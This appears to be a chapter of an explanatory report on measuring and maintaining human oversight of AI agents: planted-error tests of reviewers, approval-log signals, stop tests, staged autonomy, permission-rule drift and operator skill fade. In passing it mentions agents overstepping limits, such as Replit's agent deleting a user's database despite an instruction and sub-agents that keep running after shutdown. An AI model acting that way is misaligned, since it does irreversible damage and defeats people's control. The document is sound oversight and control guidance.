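The refund example assumed that employees stop half of the wrong payments. A shop that never measures the real figure may be paying for a check that stops very few. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks and reveals little about how people supervise agents at work, so published catch rates are a poor substitute for the shop's own measurements.

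### Planting errors

The most direct test is to slip known errors into the reviewer's normal work and count how many the reviewer stops. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends this test and also suggests replaying past near misses. The right answer to an old case may not be known, so someone first works it out with plenty of time. The company then compares that answer with what reviewers decide under their usual workload.

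A planted error must do no damage if the reviewer approves it, so a shop should change only the text of the prompt, as in the experiment with 1,053 testers.

A small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. The choice of errors matters as much as the number. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 8% of the silent defects in one task and 75% in another. A company that planted only the easier kind would overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

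Planting too many errors can also make staff stop trusting the agent. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that artificially raising a system's failure rate has this effect on operators. One planted error in every 200 requests is probably rare enough to avoid it. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. The company should leave the planted errors out of the agent's record.

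Recording where each review went wrong also helps. Dissanayake and colleagues traced 71 attempts at tasks with silent defects. Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of them, but examined a risk specific to the task in only 40. In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised it in 30 of those and fixed it in 26, and they fixed two more defects by other routes. Reviewers who check the wrong things need a list of specific risks more than extra time. In one task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal that, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

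The same test works on automated reviewers. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked AI-written drafts containing planted errors against company accounts, which it could look up one line at a time. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A deployer that cuts its automated reviewer's checks to save money should therefore measure the catch rate again.

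### What the logs can tell

Planting errors takes effort, so managers often rely on the approval rate, which the software already records. Very different teams can have the same approval rate, as in this invented example, where two teams each handle 10,000 requests and neither refuses a good action.

| | Good agent, attentive reviewer | Poor agent, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions proposed | 50 | 400 |
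| Reviewer's catch rate | 80% | 10% |
| Wrong actions refused | 40 | 40 |
| Approval rate | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Wrong actions that run | 10 | 360 |

A planted-error test distinguishes the two. Dividing the 40 correct refusals by the measured catch rate estimates the number of wrong actions the agent proposed as 50 for the first team and 400 for the second. The estimate is too low if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones.

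Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took a similar view of approval rates in 2019. It wanted monitoring to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). An average approval rate can also hide differences between cases. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes recruitment processes in which a manager weighs up successful candidates' applications but rejects others with a click because of a low automated score. An employer should therefore measure the review of rejections separately.

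Very fast approvals are a warning sign. If a colleague needs 40 seconds to read a typical request properly and most approvals arrive within three seconds, most requests are going unread. A slow approval proves less, since the reviewer may have been doing something else. Screen activity is no better as a measure of attention. In the coding study, participants spent 62% of their time not typing when they fixed a silent defect and 43% when they missed it. Perhaps they spent the extra time reading or thinking.

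A team should count approved actions that someone later undid, refusals that someone later overturned, and runs that someone interrupted. If all three counts are near zero, either the agent is very good or nobody is checking its work. Reid and colleagues would also track the length of the queue and the number of approvals per hour, and set a maximum load for each reviewer. If the load exceeded that limit, the company would slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

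### Whether anyone can stop a run

To find out whether someone can stop an agent in time, a team has to run a test. The team starts a harmless run, introduces an obvious fault without warning the person on duty, and times how long that person takes to notice, decide and stop the agent. At least one test should happen at night or on a weekend.

The time it takes to stop the agent determines how much damage the team must be able to repair. If the agent changes 30 records a minute and stopping it takes six minutes, up to 180 records may be wrong. An agent that can delete a volume in nine seconds needs a delay or prior approval, because the team couldn't stop it in time.

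A shutdown test should be timed until every agent has stopped. Some agents start other agents to do part of the work, and Reid and colleagues warn that these can keep running after the first one ends. They recommend that the shutdown signal pass automatically to every agent further down the chain, and that each have a time limit in case the signal fails.

### Loosening control in steps

A team that has these measurements can let an agent do more, one step at a time. First, the agent proposes actions without carrying them out. An employee does the work as usual without seeing the proposals, and someone then compares the proposals with what the employee did. The team should decide what counts as a serious error before the comparison starts, because it is tempting to call an error minor once the agent has made it.

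Before the agent moves on, the team needs a few hundred proposals, including awkward cases, and an explanation for every serious disagreement. Proposals can't show how the agent reacts to the results of its own actions, so the team also runs it on a test copy. Reid and colleagues suggest introducing faults there, such as a service that doesn't respond or two tools that give contradictory answers.

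Next, the agent acts with prior approval. Its record at this stage must include every wrong action it proposed, even those the reviewer stopped. Otherwise a careful reviewer could make a bad agent's record look spotless, and its errors would get through once the reviewer left. Before moving to the next stage, the team needs a low enough error rate, a measured catch rate for whoever or whatever checks the actions, a successful test of stopping the agent, and proof that the team can undo a mistake.

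Finally, the agent acts within limits, and people review a sample of its work. The sample must be partly random, or nobody will learn about errors in places they didn't think to look. Random samples are good at showing when common mistakes become more frequent, but poor at finding rare ones. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, one in 1,000 is seriously wrong, and people review 5%. A serious error happens every five days on average, but one turns up in the sample only about every 100 days. Serious errors therefore need an automatic check on every action.

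Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much review an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 tasks. The paper also cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

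Reid and colleagues compare this gradual approach to the way an employer comes to trust an apprentice. They note that the comparison is limited because nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable. A person has to answer for the decision to rely on the agent, however good its record becomes.

### How long a clean record must be

Suppose an agent has taken n actions without a serious error. If its true error rate is p and the actions are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true error rate were above 3/n, a run this clean would happen less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

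A deployer that will tolerate one serious error in 10,000 actions needs about 30,000 actions without one, which takes 150 days at 200 actions a day. If one serious error occurs in that time, the requirement rises to about 47,000 actions, or 237 days.

Even then, an agent at the limit of this tolerance would make about seven serious errors a year. The tolerance should depend on what an error costs. With the earlier figures for a reviewer's cost and catch rate, reviewing actions that could lose $200,000 is worthwhile only if at least about one in 9,000 is wrong, so a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 is roughly right. If limits reduce the possible loss to $20,000, the tolerance becomes about 1 in 1,000, and the agent needs only 3,000 clean actions, which take 15 days. At $3 per approval, building that record costs $9,000 instead of $90,000, so it is usually cheaper to tighten the limits before giving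 an agent more freedom.

The rule assumes that somebody would have noticed every serious error and that the actions are independent of one another. Both assumptions often fail. If the checker catches only 13.6% of serious errors, as the testers did, 30,000 apparently clean actions support a bound of only about 1 in 1,360. If the agent's 200 daily actions all come from one decision applied to 200 products, 150 days provide closer to 150 independent observations than 30,000, and the bound is 2%.

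An agent's track record can hardly ever justify letting it take rare actions without human approval. An agent that deletes two production volumes a month has made only 24 deletions after a year. Even if all of them were correct, the upper bound on its error rate is still about 12%, which is another reason to make deletions reversible.

A new model, tool or kind of task also makes the record weaker evidence, because the 30,000 actions came from a different arrangement. A newer model may make fewer errors overall but still make some that the old one never did. A new tool, alone or combined with the old ones, allows actions that appear nowhere in the record. If an agent has only corrected product descriptions, even 30,000 corrections are little evidence of how it would merge customer accounts. More testing beforehand can't fully replace experience, since nobody can list every sequence of actions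 a flexible agent might take. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that thorough tests of multi-step behaviour cost more than most deployers can afford.

The old record is still useful because the team can run the new model on past cases. The team can then go back one step and start a new count. If it changes models after 20,000 clean actions and the new model completes 10,000 clean actions, the cautious bound for the new model is 3 in 10,000, based only on its own actions.

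Control should tighten much faster than it loosens. If the true rate of serious errors were 1 in 10,000 actions, the chance of one in the first 1,000 would be less than 10%, so an error that early is a good reason to go back to prior approval while somebody investigates.

### Control that loosens without a decision

Few people who work with agents follow steps like these. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how Claude Code users supervise it as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many turns, each lasting from when the agent starts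 working until it stops.

Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is some evidence that people can intervene less without getting worse results, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

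The same figures could also mean that experienced users supervise less. Users who have switched off the prompts can no longer refuse an action there, so some of their extra interruptions may replace refusals. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same mix applies to experienced users, they interrupt to add context or correct something in only about 3% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

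The experienced users may also be different people from the beginners, doing different work. The study covered users who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time it was published had averaged about five a day. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the product's default at the time pushed beginners towards approving each action.

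Neither rate shows whether people step in when they should. Researchers could test this by planting a fault in the middle of a session and comparing how often beginners and experienced users stop it. Anthropic argues against rules that require approval of every action and would ask instead whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. That standard is sensible, but deployers need both a planted-fault test and a stop test to know whether they meet it.

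Permission rules loosen control less noticeably. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands as of June 2026, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. In a company with 100 active command-line users, that would be about one more person every week.

According to UpGuard, a security company, Claude Code offers to add a rule after a user has approved several similar actions, so that it doesn't have to ask again. To cover slightly different versions of a command, the rule may have to be broad, such as one that allows the agent to fetch any web address. Accepting each rule saves time and seems harmless, but nobody decides whether the rules are acceptable together.

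One user's settings show the result. *Stop asking me* (2026), a blog post about avoiding prompts, recommends a rule that allows every shell command, including those that deploy to production. The writer knows this and relies on the agent not deploying unless asked. Jason Lemkin also relied on an instruction before Replit's agent deleted his database.

Each month, a deployer can list the rules in force, remove any that nobody can justify, and compare the rest with what it decided. This would be easier if rules expired after 90 days, because unused rules would disappear by themselves.

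### Keeping the skill to take over

All these arrangements assume that a person can still do the work when the agent fails. Bainbridge, who wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, argued that automation undermines this assumption. People who only watch get no practice, so their skills fade and they recall what they know more slowly. They also lose track of the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time to do that. That person also needs more skill than usual, because something has gone wrong.

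Bainbridge cited experiments which found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She also worried that, although the first people to supervise an automated system used to do the work by hand, their successors may never learn how.

Her evidence for the loss of skill is partly indirect. She cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level while beginners overshot. From these studies and the fact that unused physical skills fade, she inferred that a former expert who has only been watching may perform like a beginner. The coding study is consistent with her view, since programming skill helped people find silent defects but experience with AI agents did not measurably help. An interviewee of Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were "getting rusty"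 because they generated everything with AI.

The problem may be smaller for agents. An engineer can often look up a forgotten command, whereas a pilot can't pause the aircraft to read. Participants in the coding study found many more defects after one round of feedback, so people can learn to review better quite quickly. Users are also getting more done. Anthropic estimated from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% between October 2025 and April 2026. But that measures what people achieve with the agent and doesn't show whether they could manage without it. A direct test would have to follow the same people through years of supervising agents.

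The safest course for a deployer is to assume that skills fade and to make practice routine. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend reserving a share of decisions for people. At the shop, each engineer could release one change a month without the agent, and customer service staff could handle some cases without its summaries. Like rollback rehearsals, these drills test whether passwords still work and instructions are up to date, and they help the team estimate realistically how long a takeover takes.

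Drills can't prepare people for every failure, because nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to teach general strategies, using rare faults that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't. Where stopping is simple and cheap, she preferred an automatic shutdown, so that nobody has to take over. A shop can switch off an agent that writes product descriptions and wait until Monday, so drills should concentrate on services that have to keep running, such as payments. Drills matter most where the agent rarely fails, because staff there get the least practice from real problems.

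### A record of the decision

A deployer should write down what it has decided, so that someone can later tell a deliberate change from a gradual one. One page is enough for each type of action. The record needs a review date. EU trading firms do their self-assessment yearly, which is too long an interval if the agent's model may change several times in between. This example is for the shop's agent, and its figures are invented.

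| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting | From 1 December 2026, the agent may change prices on the live site without asking, by up to 10% and on up to 20 products at a time. Larger changes need prior approval. The shop's database enforces both limits. |
| Owner | The head of online sales, with the on-call engineer as deputy. Either can restore prior approval immediately, without giving a reason. |
| Largest likely loss | $20,000, including refunds to customers who paid too much |
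| Evidence on errors | The agent proposed 3,000 separate price decisions in 15 days, with no serious error, so the upper bound is about 1 in 1,000. A program compared every price with the approved list and caught all 60 planted errors. |
| Evidence on reviewers | People who approved the changes caught 3 of 20 planted errors, so their approval added little. |
| Evidence on stopping | An unannounced test on a Sunday took six minutes, long enough for 180 wrong prices. The team restored all of them in ten minutes. |
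| Not yet tested | Seasonal sales and prices in foreign currencies, which still need prior approval |
| Continuing checks | The program compares every price. An employee reviews ten random changes a day, and the team repeats the planted errors and the stop test every month. |
| Conditions for tightening | Prior approval returns after one serious error, a planted error that the program misses, or a stop test that takes more than ten minutes. It also returns when the agent gets a new model, tool or kind of task. |
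| Review date | 1 March 2027. If the owner doesn't renew the setting by then, prior approval returns automatically. |
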